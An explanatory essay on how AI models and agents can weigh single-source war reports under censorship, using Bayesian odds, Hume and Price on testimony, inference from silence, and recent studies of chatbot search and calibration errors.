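# How AI Agents Should Treat Single-Source Claims Under Wartime Censorship

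## The problem: one report, restricted reporting and a model that must answer

In wartime, the first news of an event often comes from one of the warring parties, and the people best placed to check it may risk prison if they do. Editors and historians have long worked under these conditions, and AI models now do too. People ask chatbots about the news within hours of an event, and some models also carry out tasks based on what they read.

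In this invented case, Northland and Southland are at war. At six in the morning, Northland's defence ministry announces that its missiles destroyed an ammunition depot outside the Southland port of Tarn. Southland's law makes it a crime to film, describe or publish the effects of an enemy strike. By noon, forty news sites carry the story, nearly all of them relying on one news agency's dispatch about the announcement. Nobody in Tarn has published anything. A user asks a chatbot whether Northland hit the depot last night.

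A model that answers "yes" is relying on the word of a ministry that wants the world to think its missiles work. Answering "no" would mean treating the lack of other reports as evidence, though Southland's law would prevent those reports whether or not anything exploded. The model could accurately say "There is no independent confirmation", but a user who has never heard of the law will probably take that to mean no.

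### The basic terms

The claim about Tarn is a single-source claim, meaning that every known report of it traces back to one origin, however many outlets repeat it. Northland's ministry is an interested party, a source that gains or loses depending on whether people believe the claim. Southland's government is one too, since it may want to hide the loss of a depot. Ministries also announce strikes that really happened, so a model cannot dismiss a statement just because its source has an interest in the outcome.

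Credence means degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. It is less obvious where to find such a number in a language model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities that a model computes for its next words, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and its behaviour, such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree, and in practice users rely on the stated confidence and the behaviour.

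Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If C is a model's stated confidence and Z is 1 when its answer is correct and 0 when it is not, perfect calibration means that Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C. For example, seven in ten of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are correct. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer has no calibration error if that confidence equals its overall accuracy. If 60% of a war's announcements are true, a model can assign 0.6 to each and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell the true ones from the false. War also makes calibration harder to measure, because scoring a forecast requires someone to find out eventually what happened. If censorship lasts longer than interest in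 an event, nobody may find out, and the claims left for scoring will presumably be the ones that were easier to check.

A model can make two kinds of error about Tarn. It can state a false claim as fact (false acceptance) or deny a true one (false rejection). It can easily avoid either error by committing the other. For example, a model that denies everything an interested party says will never pass on propaganda as fact, but it will tell users that real attacks did not happen.

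### Thinly reported, censored and contested claims

"Unconfirmed" covers several situations that call for different handling.

Some claims have only one source because hardly anyone else is there to report. Journalism Pakistan's *Five ways war destroys independent journalism* describes how the war in Sudan has destroyed newsrooms and displaced reporters. A single aid worker may be the only source for an attack on a village there, even if no official has forbidden others to report it. The sensible response to a thinly reported claim is to search harder, in local languages and small outlets, and to expect that further reports may come late or never.

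A censored claim is different because witnesses and reporters nearby may know what happened. Searching more of the outlets the censor controls will not help much. The model needs to know what the restriction covers and whom it binds, and then look for sources outside its reach. Some restrictions go beyond particular subjects. In March 2026 Dubai's police prohibited any content that "contradicts official announcements", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran is the first war of the social-media age*. Under such a rule, the only lawful account is the official one, which comes from an interested party.

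A contested claim draws many statements, but they cannot all be true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) recounts that after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine for the damage. A model that reported only that "both sides blame each other" would have misled its user, because the evidence supported one side. When a claim is contested, a model should compare the evidence and attribute each statement to whoever made it.

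A claim can be both contested and censored. *Iran's Digital Darkness*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), describes one such case. Israel claimed that the spokesperson of Iran's wartime command was a fabrication, Iran denied it, and restrictions left journalists practically unable to check. The Tarn claim starts out censored and also becomes contested once Southland denies it. Southland's government has made it illegal for anyone to contradict that denial with pictures.

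Wartime censorship here means any state restriction on reporting a war. It takes four forms, and there are recent examples of each in the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

- Prior review obliges journalists to submit material to a censor before they publish it; Israel, which has a military censor, sent journalists extended instructions that June, as Gann reported in *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten* (2026).
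- Denial of access keeps reporters away from the place itself, as the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Jordan did with conflict areas, according to EFF's *War as a Pretext* (2026), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.
- A criminal penalty leaves people able to see an event but threatens them if they describe it, and Iran's judiciary declared any filming or reporting of strikes on Iranian positions to be evidence of cooperation with the enemy, as CPJ's *Press freedom violations in the Middle East during the Iran war*, a timeline by the Committee to Protect Journalists, records.
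- A communications shutdown cuts the lines by which anyone could send a report out, and in Iran it brought internet connectivity down to about 4% of normal on the first day of the war, in figures that CPJ quotes from the monitoring group NetBlocks.

### From the event to the answer

A chatbot has no correspondent in Tarn. It forms a view of the strike in several steps, and an error at any step can be impossible to detect from the answer.

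The model starts from the text it was trained on, which stops at a cutoff date. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a training cutoff of June 2026, and the company released the model on 1 September, so it was at least two months behind the news on its first day. Anthropic gives the same cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Neither model learned about last night's strike in training. Training does supply background, such as whether Northland owns missiles of that range, how its ministry has behaved before, and whether the two countries were at war in June. Some of this will be out of date, but it still affects which reports the model accepts. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models updates to facts they already knew and counted the updates as true. Three of the models accepted only between 11% and 39% of the updates, even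 when shown three identical reports of each one.

In many products, the model then decides whether to search the web at all. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude decides from the prompt when to search, and recent events are among the triggers. If a model wrongly decides not to search, the user gets an answer based on older training data. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, when news organisations were already covering the event, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and the reply began "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched and answered correctly. They concluded in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) that the earlier error probably came from how ChatGPT chose when to search,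 since nobody would have retrained the model so quickly.

If the model does search, it writes its own queries. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models turn a conversational question into several searches, send them to ordinary search engines, and may then reorder the ranked results. The wording of the query already biases the results. "Northland missile strike Tarn depot" will match pages that repeat the ministry's phrases. A query in Southland's language about a fire near the port could bring up something else, such as a road closure notice.

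The model then reads some of the pages. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, it can first write and run code that filters the results, keeping only what it considers relevant. Developers can also limit a search to a list of approved sites. Finding the right page appears to be where the process most often fails. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced over 70% of chatbots' errors on fresh news to this step. Local details were especially hard to find, and a careful reader would want them in the case of Tarn.

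When a search runs properly but matches nothing, Anthropic's tool returns an empty list. This matters under censorship because the list looks the same whether nothing happened, the law stopped people from writing about what happened, or the search engine has not yet indexed what they wrote. The model needs knowledge from elsewhere to tell these cases apart.

Last, the model writes one answer from what it has read and attaches citations. Google describes the same sequence for its Gemini models, from prompt to queries to a synthesised response with links. The user receives a paragraph instead of a search engine's list of results and, as Kerche and colleagues note, is less likely to open the sources or even to see which ones informed the reply.

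### Where the single origin disappears

The forty pages about Tarn all derive from one statement, and much of the evidence of this can be lost before the model reads them. Copying is common in the news business. In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They regard this as a lower bound because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were news-agency copy, 40 came from titles under one owner, 22 were other syndicated material and 8 reproduced the same press release or statement. Most of the other 28 were false matches. Client newspapers often cut the agency's credit line and trim the text. The team's software still detected 92% of copies edited this way, but it detected none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded while keeping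 every fact.

Retrieval can lose the origin again. CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, an earlier Tow Center test, found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. Suzgun and colleagues found that most of the chatbots in their study reached correct answers through secondary sources, though they partly attribute this to publishers that forbid AI companies to collect their pages. Each result in Anthropic's tool consists of an address, a title, a date and the content of the page, with no separate field for where the page got its information. If the text does not mention the agency or the ministry, the result will not identify it.

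The attribution then disappears as the claim is repeated. The agency writes that Northland's defence ministry "said it had destroyed" a depot. A headline shortens this to "Northland destroys depot", and the chatbot, given five such headlines, writes that several outlets report the destruction of the depot. The ministry may have lied, but nobody else needs to have done so. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes dropped qualifiers of this kind, such as by describing a proposed measure as enacted, but this accounted for only a small share of the errors they classified. The larger danger may well be that attribution is lost before the reports reach the model, where the model cannot detect the loss.

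A model cannot always recover a report's origin by reading more closely. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves this for two reports that agree. The second report should strengthen belief if its author gathered the facts separately, but not if it copies the first. The two reports may be word for word the same in either case, so no rule based only on their content can be right in both. A model that treats every agreeing page as confirmation will tend towards accepting false claims, while one that assumes every agreeing page is a copy will discard real confirmation, which may be scarce under censorship.

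### When the model acts

Now suppose a shipping company has given an AI agent authority to reroute its vessels, and one of them is due in Tarn tonight. A chatbot can write "Northland says it struck a depot near the port" and leave the reader to look further. The agent has to turn the ship or let it sail on, and it can't express doubt through either action. It may have less disruptive options, such as slowing the ship or waking a human dispatcher, but carrying on as planned is also a choice, and it may be the dangerous one if the claim is true.

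Agents also keep records for their own later use. If this one notes "Tarn: depot destroyed, port unsafe", it or another agent will read the note at the next step without the hedges that surrounded the claim in the morning. The search tool that Anthropic supplies for its managed agents is on by default and comes without citations, which makes it harder to trace the claim back to the ministry. Having two more agents check the first doesn't help much, because all three would be reading the same forty pages. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents which share a model family, a collection of documents or an upstream tool may provide far less independent information than their number suggests.

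A model must decide what to believe about Tarn, what to say and what to do. The answers may differ, partly because the announcement contains several claims. Northland almost certainly made the announcement. It is less certain that missiles landed near the port, and less certain still that they destroyed a depot. A credence of 0.7, for example, that something hit the area might justify telling the user that a strike probably took place, that Northland is the only source, and that a law keeps witnesses quiet. That credence would not justify writing that the depot is gone, but it might be more than enough reason to hold a ship offshore until morning.

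## How much one report should change belief

To judge how likely it is that a reported strike happened, a model needs to estimate how likely the strike was before anyone reported it, called the prior, and how far the report should move that figure. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

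### Two sources for one strike

For a claim H and a report E, with the vertical bar read as "given", the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds after the report, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

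Suppose Northland fires missiles at a Southland air base, and similar attacks have hit their target one time in five, so the prior probability of a hit is 0.2. Northland's ministry then announces a hit. It would do so with probability 0.9 if the missiles had hit the base and 0.3 if they had missed, since pilots and analysts overestimate damage and the ministry likes good news. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises the odds of a hit from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 0.43.

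Suppose that Northland has said nothing and Southland's ministry admits the hit. Southland prefers to hide such losses, so it would admit a real hit with a probability of only 0.3. It would announce a hit that had not happened with a probability of perhaps 0.01, for example after a confused report from the base. The likelihood ratio is therefore 30, which raises the odds of a hit from 0.25 to 7.5 and the credence to about 0.88.

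Counting attacks gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 such attacks, 200 hit the base. Northland claims a hit after 180 of these and after 240 of the 800 misses, so 180 of its 420 claims are true. Southland admits 60 of the hits and wrongly reports a hit after 8 of the misses, so 60 of its 68 admissions are true.

One source can therefore be enough. Both ministries are interested parties, but a rule that required a second source before believing either would treat Northland's claim, at 0.43, the same as Southland's admission, at 0.88. A ministry's interest affects the likelihood ratio mostly through the denominator, which is the probability of hearing the report if it is false. Northland's interest raises that probability, while Southland's lowers it, which makes Southland's admission what lawyers call a statement against interest. Northland's claim still more than doubles the credence. An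 agent that waits for an admission will miss the 140 of 200 real hits that Southland never admits.

These probabilities are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the hardest one to guess, the chance of a false report. If Southland hoped to obtain foreign air defences by exaggerating its losses, it might falsely report a hit after 5% of misses. The ratio would then fall from 30 to 6 and the credence from 0.88 to 0.6.

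Language models discount reported information, but not by much. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 15 model configurations a series of everyday scenes, each followed by a sentence that made some conclusion more or less likely. When the sentence began "Here is something else you learned", the models' probabilities moved in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. "Someone said that" reduced the movement in 13 of the configurations, but only by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The scenes had no correct probabilities, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether the models moved too far. An unnamed "someone" also has no obvious motive to lie, unlike a ministry at war. Still, developers should probably not assume that adding "Northland said" to a boast will make a model discount it enough.

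### Announcements that would come either way

If Northland's ministry announces a hit after every attack, the announcement is equally probable whether the missiles hit or missed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.2. "They would say that anyway" is therefore a reason to keep the prior, though people often mistake it for a reason to believe the opposite. The announcement would be evidence of a miss only if Northland claimed hits more often after misses than after hits. That is possible if the ministry uses such claims to cover up failures, but a model would need evidence of it.

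An announcement can be informative on one point and not on another. If Northland always claims success but only names targets it has fired at, its statement shows that it attacked the base but gives no evidence about whether it hit.

A message can become informative again if its sender has a reputation to lose. In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, the philosopher David Hume wanted witnesses who had "a great deal to lose" if caught lying, and who described events so public that any lie was bound to be exposed. The second condition often fails in war. Southland bans publishing the effects of strikes to keep information from Northland, but the ban also protects Northland's false boasts, because a resident who photographs the undamaged runway to refute one may go to prison.

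Checkable detail helps in a similar way. If Northland says that it set fire to the third hangar from the road at ten past three, a satellite company can check. A ministry that expects this will be less willing to report a fire that didn't happen. Details that nobody can check are easy to make up, and a model may find them just as convincing. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, stated higher confidence when the evidence was more specific or came from a more authoritative source, though their answers did not always become more accurate.

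Third, a report can be more credible when the speaker takes a risk to make it. If someone risks prison to send out a video, that is evidence for the video to the extent that people with false stories would not take the same risk. A report can also be more credible when the speaker no longer has a reward for lying. Hume retells the Roman historian Tacitus's account of witnesses who said they had seen the emperor Vespasian cure a blind man, and who kept saying so after Vespasian's family had lost power and could no longer reward a lie. Hume thought this was about as good as testimony gets, but he still did not believe it, because of what the witnesses were claiming.

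### Hume and Price on startling reports

Hume's argument goes as follows.

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, so we should believe things in proportion to the evidence.
2. We trust testimony because we have found that reports usually match the facts. There is no other connection between a report and an event.
3. The strength of testimony therefore varies. It is weaker when the witnesses are few, contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak too hesitantly or too vehemently.
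4. Experience also teaches us how often events of the reported kind happen, and the rarer they are, the more this counts against the report.
5. A miracle violates a law of nature. Such laws rest on experience without exceptions, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be.
6. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

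War reports seldom involve miracles, but the first four steps apply to anything unusual. Hume also says that wise people are wary of "every report which favours the passion of the reporter", including reports that glorify the reporter's country. He asks how anyone could now tell who won the battle of Pharsalia if Caesar's and Pompey's factions had both claimed victory and each side's historians had repeated its claim.

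Richard Price, who had Bayes' theorem published after Bayes died, answered Hume in a dissertation reprinted in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price imagines a newspaper that mostly prints uncommon events and is right two times in three. It carries nine such stories, such as a man reaching his hundredth year or a woman having triplets. Each event is rarer than an error by the newspaper, so a follower of Hume would reject all nine stories, although six are true. Similarly, any particular lottery result is enormously improbable before the draw, yet people rightly believe an ordinary report of it. Price concludes that improbability as such does not make witnesses less able to report the truth, just as someone who can recognise a man six feet tall can also recognise one eight feet tall.

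Price did think improbability matters when it gives people a reason to deceive. If some friends bet that a certain number will come up first in a lottery, and a man who knows about the bet but has no money on it tells them it did, they will hardly believe him. They will believe a stranger who says the same thing without having heard of the bet, because he probably had no reason to name that number except that he heard it drawn.

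Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, argues that Hume and Price both wrongly assumed that a given kind of testimony is equally reliable whatever it reports. One of Millican's examples is a yes-or-no test for a condition that one person in a million has. If the test is wrong once in 1,000 times, then among a million people it will flag about 1,000 healthy ones and the one who is ill, so nearly every positive result is false. Hume's comparison works here because the test can be wrong in only one way, whereas a lottery report can be wrong in thousands. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and a careless newspaper clerk writes down a random wrong number 1% of the time. The chance that your number wins and the clerk reports it is 0.0001 × 0.99. The chance that it loses and the clerk reports it by mistake is 0.9999 × 0.01 × 1/9,999. The first is 99 times the second, so if the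 clerk reports your number, you should be 99% confident that you have won.

Millican therefore replaces Hume's rule with a narrower one. Testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that particular event would be less probable than the event itself. Suppose the chance that Northland sinks Southland's flagship on a given night is 1 in 1,000. Northland's ministry would announce a real sinking with probability 0.9 and would falsely announce this one on 1 night in 100. If it announces the sinking, an agent's credence should be only about 0.08. Southland's navy might admit a real loss with probability 0.3 and wrongly announce this one on 1 night in 10,000. Its statement alone would raise the credence to 0.75.

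Hume was right that a startling claim needs better evidence, but a single report can supply it, as Price argued. Price's lottery is a poor model for propaganda because a clerk who misreports the winning number could name any of 9,999 others, while propagandists tend to invent events like the loss of a flagship. The lottery is a better model for details that nobody had a motive to choose, such as which field a stray missile landed in.

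The prior should come from the war itself wherever possible, because attacks that were unheard of a year ago may now happen weekly. A model that judges a war by what it learned about peacetime is like the king of Siam in Price's story, who refused to believe in frost. Hume tells the same story about an Indian prince and says that he "reasoned justly", but Price blames the king's ignorance, since experience of one climate is weak evidence about another. As Earman says, an adequate theory must allow evidence to establish even something like a UFO landing, and must also give little credibility to most actual reports of such things.

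### Whether testimony deserves trust by default

A model often has no record from which to estimate how a speaker behaves, and philosophers disagree about what a hearer should do in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* frames the question around a default rule that hearers may accept what someone asserts unless they have a special reason to object.

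C. A. J. Coady defended default trust in *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992). He mainly attacked Hume's second step, the appeal to experience that reports are usually right. Nobody has personally compared more than a tiny share of reports with the facts, so this "experience" consists largely of other people's reports. As Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory. His argument seems even stronger for a chatbot, which learned nearly everything it knows about who lies from text that people wrote. Tyler Burge argued similarly in *Content Preservation* (1993) that we are entitled to accept what others present to us as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it.

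Elizabeth Fricker disagrees. In *Telling and Trusting* (1995), a response to Coady, and in related work, Fricker argues that we need grounds to think a particular speaker is sincere and competent on the subject, though we needn't justify trust in testimony as a whole. Fricker considers it gullible to believe people without watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

The dispute makes little difference to how a model should treat Northland's boast. Coady and Burge both let contrary reasons override the default of trusting testimony, and a warring ministry's interest in looking strong is such a reason. They would disagree more with Fricker about an unknown resident of Tarn who writes that the port is on fire. A model can't see the resident's face or hear any hesitation, so it has little evidence for judging whether the resident is sincere. On Fricker's view, it would then have little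 reason to believe the message, while on Burge's view it would have some reason by default.

In terms of Bayes' rule, default trust means giving an unknown speaker's report a starting likelihood ratio above 1. This seems right even in war for bystanders describing what they could easily see, since most people who say there is a fire outside have seen one. It is less safe when governments write posts posing as bystanders, and the more they do this, the closer the starting ratio should be to 1. The wartime default should therefore be weaker, and it should cover ordinary people describing ordinary matters but not a government describing its own victories.

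Models can trust a claim too much because of where it appears to come from. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presented models with the same false claim from different sources. Models followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief, and claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool were particularly influential. Models may give the same trust to a ministry's statement they find through a search tool, even though the tool only retrieved the statement and didn't verify it.

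### A liar, a stranger and a victim

Suppose that Southland's ministry has concealed nine out of ten hits on its air bases, and this morning it admits one. The admission is still good evidence of a hit, because the ministry's past lies have all hidden damage rather than invented it. If the ministry admits a real hit with probability 0.1 and invents one with probability 0.01, the likelihood ratio is 10, and an agent's credence should rise from 0.2 to about 0.71. An agent that scored the ministry only by how often it tells the truth would wrongly doubt the admission. Intelligence services grade a source and its report separately partly because an unreliable source can still give a credible report.

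The model should still check exactly what the ministry has admitted. A ministry that says "falling debris caused a small fire" admits a fire but denies a direct hit, and "small" may well be another lie. A government can also admit a minor loss to hide a larger one. An admission that hurts it with one audience may help it with another, for example when it admits heavy damage as part of a request for weapons.

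Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested how far models rely on a source's record. They gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and stated how often each had been right before. Most of the larger models could say almost every time which source had the better record. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the better record, a shift of 100 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.7's choices shifted by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6.3 and Qwen3.8-27B's by none. These cases had no correct answer, so a larger shift isn't necessarily better. Whether the current report fully identified its subject changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 4.8 points. A model that follows records this closely might reject a habitual liar's admission against his own interest, though the scenarios did not test such admissions.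 Instructions can change how much a model relies on records, since adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised their effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models.

An anonymous eyewitness poses the opposite problem because they have no record at all. Someone with a view of the air base posts that there were two explosions and that a fuel tank is burning. Few people would dare to post this, so suppose the probability of such a post is 0.2 if the missiles hit and 0.02 if they missed. The ratio is again 10 and the credence about 0.71. If Northland's agents often fabricate posts like this, the second probability might be 0.1, and the credence would be only 0.33. Access to the scene makes an honest mistake less likely, but the poster may be pretending to have it.

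Price's story about the bet suggests checking whether the post came before Northland's announcement. A witness who posted first resembles the stranger who knew nothing of the bet, because little except the explosion would have led an ordinary person to name that base, though Northland's agents could have known the target in advance. A later post may just repeat the news. The model should also rely on the witness only for what they could see. Someone on a roof can report a fire but probably can't tell which missile caused it.

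Models could trust a lone witness too little or too much. Jhang, summarising earlier work by Schuster and colleagues, reports that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media when their claims conflict. A model might therefore accept a ministry's denial over an honest neighbour's account. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) found that models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblower than people did. A model that is equally charitable towards an anonymous poster may fail to consider that the poster could be a plant.

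Finally, suppose that Southland spent years bombing villages and falsely denying it, and now says that a Northland missile has hit one of its markets. The accusation serves Southland's interest, so it deserves less credence than an admission would. The old denials show that the government is willing to lie, but they are weak evidence that it invents attacks. Inventing an attack is harder than denying one, because it requires a damaged market and people who say they were there. With a prior of 0.2, if Southland would report a real attack with probability 0.95 and invent one with probability 0.1, the credence should be about 0.70. If Southland has a history of staging attacks, and would invent this one with probability 0.5, the credence should be about 0.32. A "record of lying" doesn't by itself show which figure applies, so the model should find out what the lies were about. It also needs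 a separate estimate for the number of dead, which Southland could exaggerate even if the attack was real.

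## What silence and denial show when reporting is censored

Nobody in Tarn has written about the depot. Suppose Southland's government now denies that anything happened there. To judge whether the silence and the denial count against Northland's announcement, a model has to estimate what the residents and the government would have said if the announcement were true.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

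People draw conclusions from silence all the time. Someone who has had the local radio on for 20 minutes without hearing about a protest can reasonably conclude that there is no protest in the city centre. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this reasoning in his book *Relying on Others* (2010) and in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Applied to Tarn, it goes like this:

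1. If missiles had destroyed the depot, someone other than Northland would have reported it by now, and I would have seen the report.
2. I have seen no such report.
3. Therefore missiles did not destroy the depot.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a model can check the second premise by searching. The first is much harder to establish. Palermos (2015), in *Spreading the Credit*, quotes five conditions that Goldberg considers jointly sufficient for a belief of this kind to count as knowledge:

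- Some people in the hearer's community tend to report on such matters.
- They reliably uncover the truth about them and publish it.
- They have had enough time to do so.
- The hearer has in fact come across no report.
- The hearer would have come across a report if anyone had made one.

Under censorship, the first premise of the argument fails because people no longer reliably uncover and publish the truth. Residents of Tarn could see a burning depot from their windows, but the law stops them from saying so. If a government keeps reporters away from the site, the reporters may never find out what happened. The premise can also fail without a censor, for example when newsrooms have closed, the announcement is only an hour old, or the model has searched only in English.

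Goldberg and Palermos disagree about what makes such a belief justified. Goldberg holds that two people with the same thoughts can differ in how reliable their beliefs are, because one of them lives in a society with better reporting. Palermos replies that justification depends on whether each person has adjusted their expectations to the society they live in. A model needs this adjustment more than most people do, since it answers questions about fires in both Chicago and Tehran and would make serious mistakes if it expected the same reporting from both cities.

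*Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) argues that reasoning from silence can justify dismissing a surprising claim, so a model that misjudges how well an area is reported can reject true news. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) adds that people can wrongly believe they would have heard if a claim were true, and that their own thinking may not reveal the mistake. Levy also limits the argument to matters that would attract attention. Silence might be fair evidence that the whole port of Tarn has not been flattened, but it is almost no evidence about whether one warehouse was hit.

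Levy thinks this kind of reasoning can still work under some censorship. He gives the example of a ban on airing certain objections to scientific claims, which does little harm if the experts have considered the objections anyway. Wartime censorship is usually worse because it withholds the fact in question. But a ban on pictures of military sites leaves silence about a hospital nearly as informative as before.

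### Putting a number on coverage

Coverage is the chance that, if an event of this kind had happened, someone would have reported it where the model can see it. Let c be the coverage and p the credence before the model searches. If the event happened, the model finds nothing with probability 1 − c. If it didn't happen, the model finds nothing with a probability close to 1, assuming that people rarely invent such reports. Bayes' rule then gives:

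P(event | silence) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, searches for reports that confirm it, and finds none. If a true event would go unreported only 5% of the time, this silence lowers the credence to 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. If a true event would go unreported 90% of the time, the same silence lowers it only to 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, argue that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong where a source reliably makes the facts available. The formula supports this, since silence is some evidence of absence whenever coverage is above zero. Under strict censorship, however, silence may be such weak evidence that the slogan is nearly right.

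An agent should weigh silence together with what the interested party has said. In the earlier example of the air base, Northland's announcement raised the credence in a hit from 0.2 to about 0.43. If everyone else then stays silent, a chatbot that assumes peacetime coverage of 0.95 would lower its credence to about 0.04 and deny the strike. A chatbot that takes Southland's law into account would use coverage of 0.1 and lower its credence only to about 0.40.

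### What each government's rules hide

Coverage depends on the event as well as the country, so a model needs to know what each set of rules forbids.

Israel's military censor mostly restricts reporting about military sites. On 16 June 2025, three days into the twelve-day war with Iran, the chief censor banned filming damage at or near these sites, according to France 24 (2025). The order also prohibited wide shots of impact sites from drones or fixed cameras, and broadcasting the exact address of an impact near a security facility. Two days later the censor required anyone broadcasting the aftermath of an attack on a military site, even on social media, to get approval first. CPJ's *Israel censors foreign press coverage of Iranian strike sites* (2025) adds that on 20 June ministers declared it a crime to broadcast from any impact site without written permission.

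In March 2026 Israel's censor forbade all reporting on impacts in or around security sites but permitted filming at civilian ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran is the first war of the social media age* (2026). Journalists also had to submit material about interceptor stocks and weaknesses in Israel's defences, according to Ziv's *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran* (2026). The chief censor said the purpose was "to prevent assistance to the enemy during wartime". The gaps are hard to see from outside because media outlets are not supposed to say that the censor has changed a story. +972 Magazine analysed about 20,000 items that journalists submitted in 2024 and found that the censor banned more than 1,600 and cut parts of another 6,000, according to CJR's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026).

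Iran's restrictions were much broader. Its internet shutdown lasted 88 days and hid damage to homes as well as to missile sites. CPJ reports that connectivity fell to around 1% of normal and that the few who kept access included some government-linked media. A post from inside Iran was therefore more likely than usual to come from the government's side. The judiciary banned filming strikes on the grounds that it helped the enemy, but military secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole shutdown, since the authorities had also cut the internet in January, during mass protests.

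Gulf governments mostly cited public order to justify censorship. Dubai's police said that forbidden content might cause panic or threaten public safety. The Emirates threatened up to a year in prison for photographing damage from Iranian attacks, and Bahrain gave similar warnings. Qatar's interior ministry said it had arrested more than 500 people for filming and circulating unauthorised clips. In the Emirates, 35 people faced arrest over "misleading content", and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that some of this material was real. These governments also had a commercial reason to look calm, because their economies depend on foreign residents. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan restricted reports about their own defensive operations, so a lack of reports from those countries would be weak evidence of how many missiles got through.

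Russia punishes people who document its military dead. In September 2026 a court in Yaroslavl sentenced a man to 14 years in a penal colony for photographing the gravestones of soldiers killed in Ukraine, according to Lrytas' *Rusijoje prasidėjo medžioklė* (2026). Prosecutors have brought treason charges in closed trials, alleging cooperation with Ukrainian intelligence. The news outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service have still collected almost 283,000 names of the dead, partly from social media and local news. Britain's foreign ministry and Dutch intelligence put Russia's losses at more than half a million soldiers. If that figure refers to deaths, the list covers at most about 57% of the dead, so a soldier's absence from it is weak evidence that he is alive.

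### True reports that give a false picture

Selective censorship distorts the overall record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose Northland's missiles hit 20 military and 20 civilian sites, and Southland's censor passes reports of 1 military site and 18 civilian ones. A reader of the news sees a ratio of 1 to 18 instead of 1 to 1, and may conclude that Northland aims at homes or that its missiles never reach a base. Checking each of the 19 reports would not reveal the problem, because all of them are true.

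A model that knew the coverage of each kind of site could estimate the true number of hits by dividing the reported number by the coverage. Here 1/0.05 and 18/0.9 both give 20 hits. But nobody outside the censor's office knows these rates, and a small error in a low rate changes the estimate a lot. If the model guessed a military coverage of 0.1, it would estimate 10 hits on military sites, and if it guessed 0.02, it would estimate 50. It would be safer for the model to say that it cannot work out the ratio from the news.

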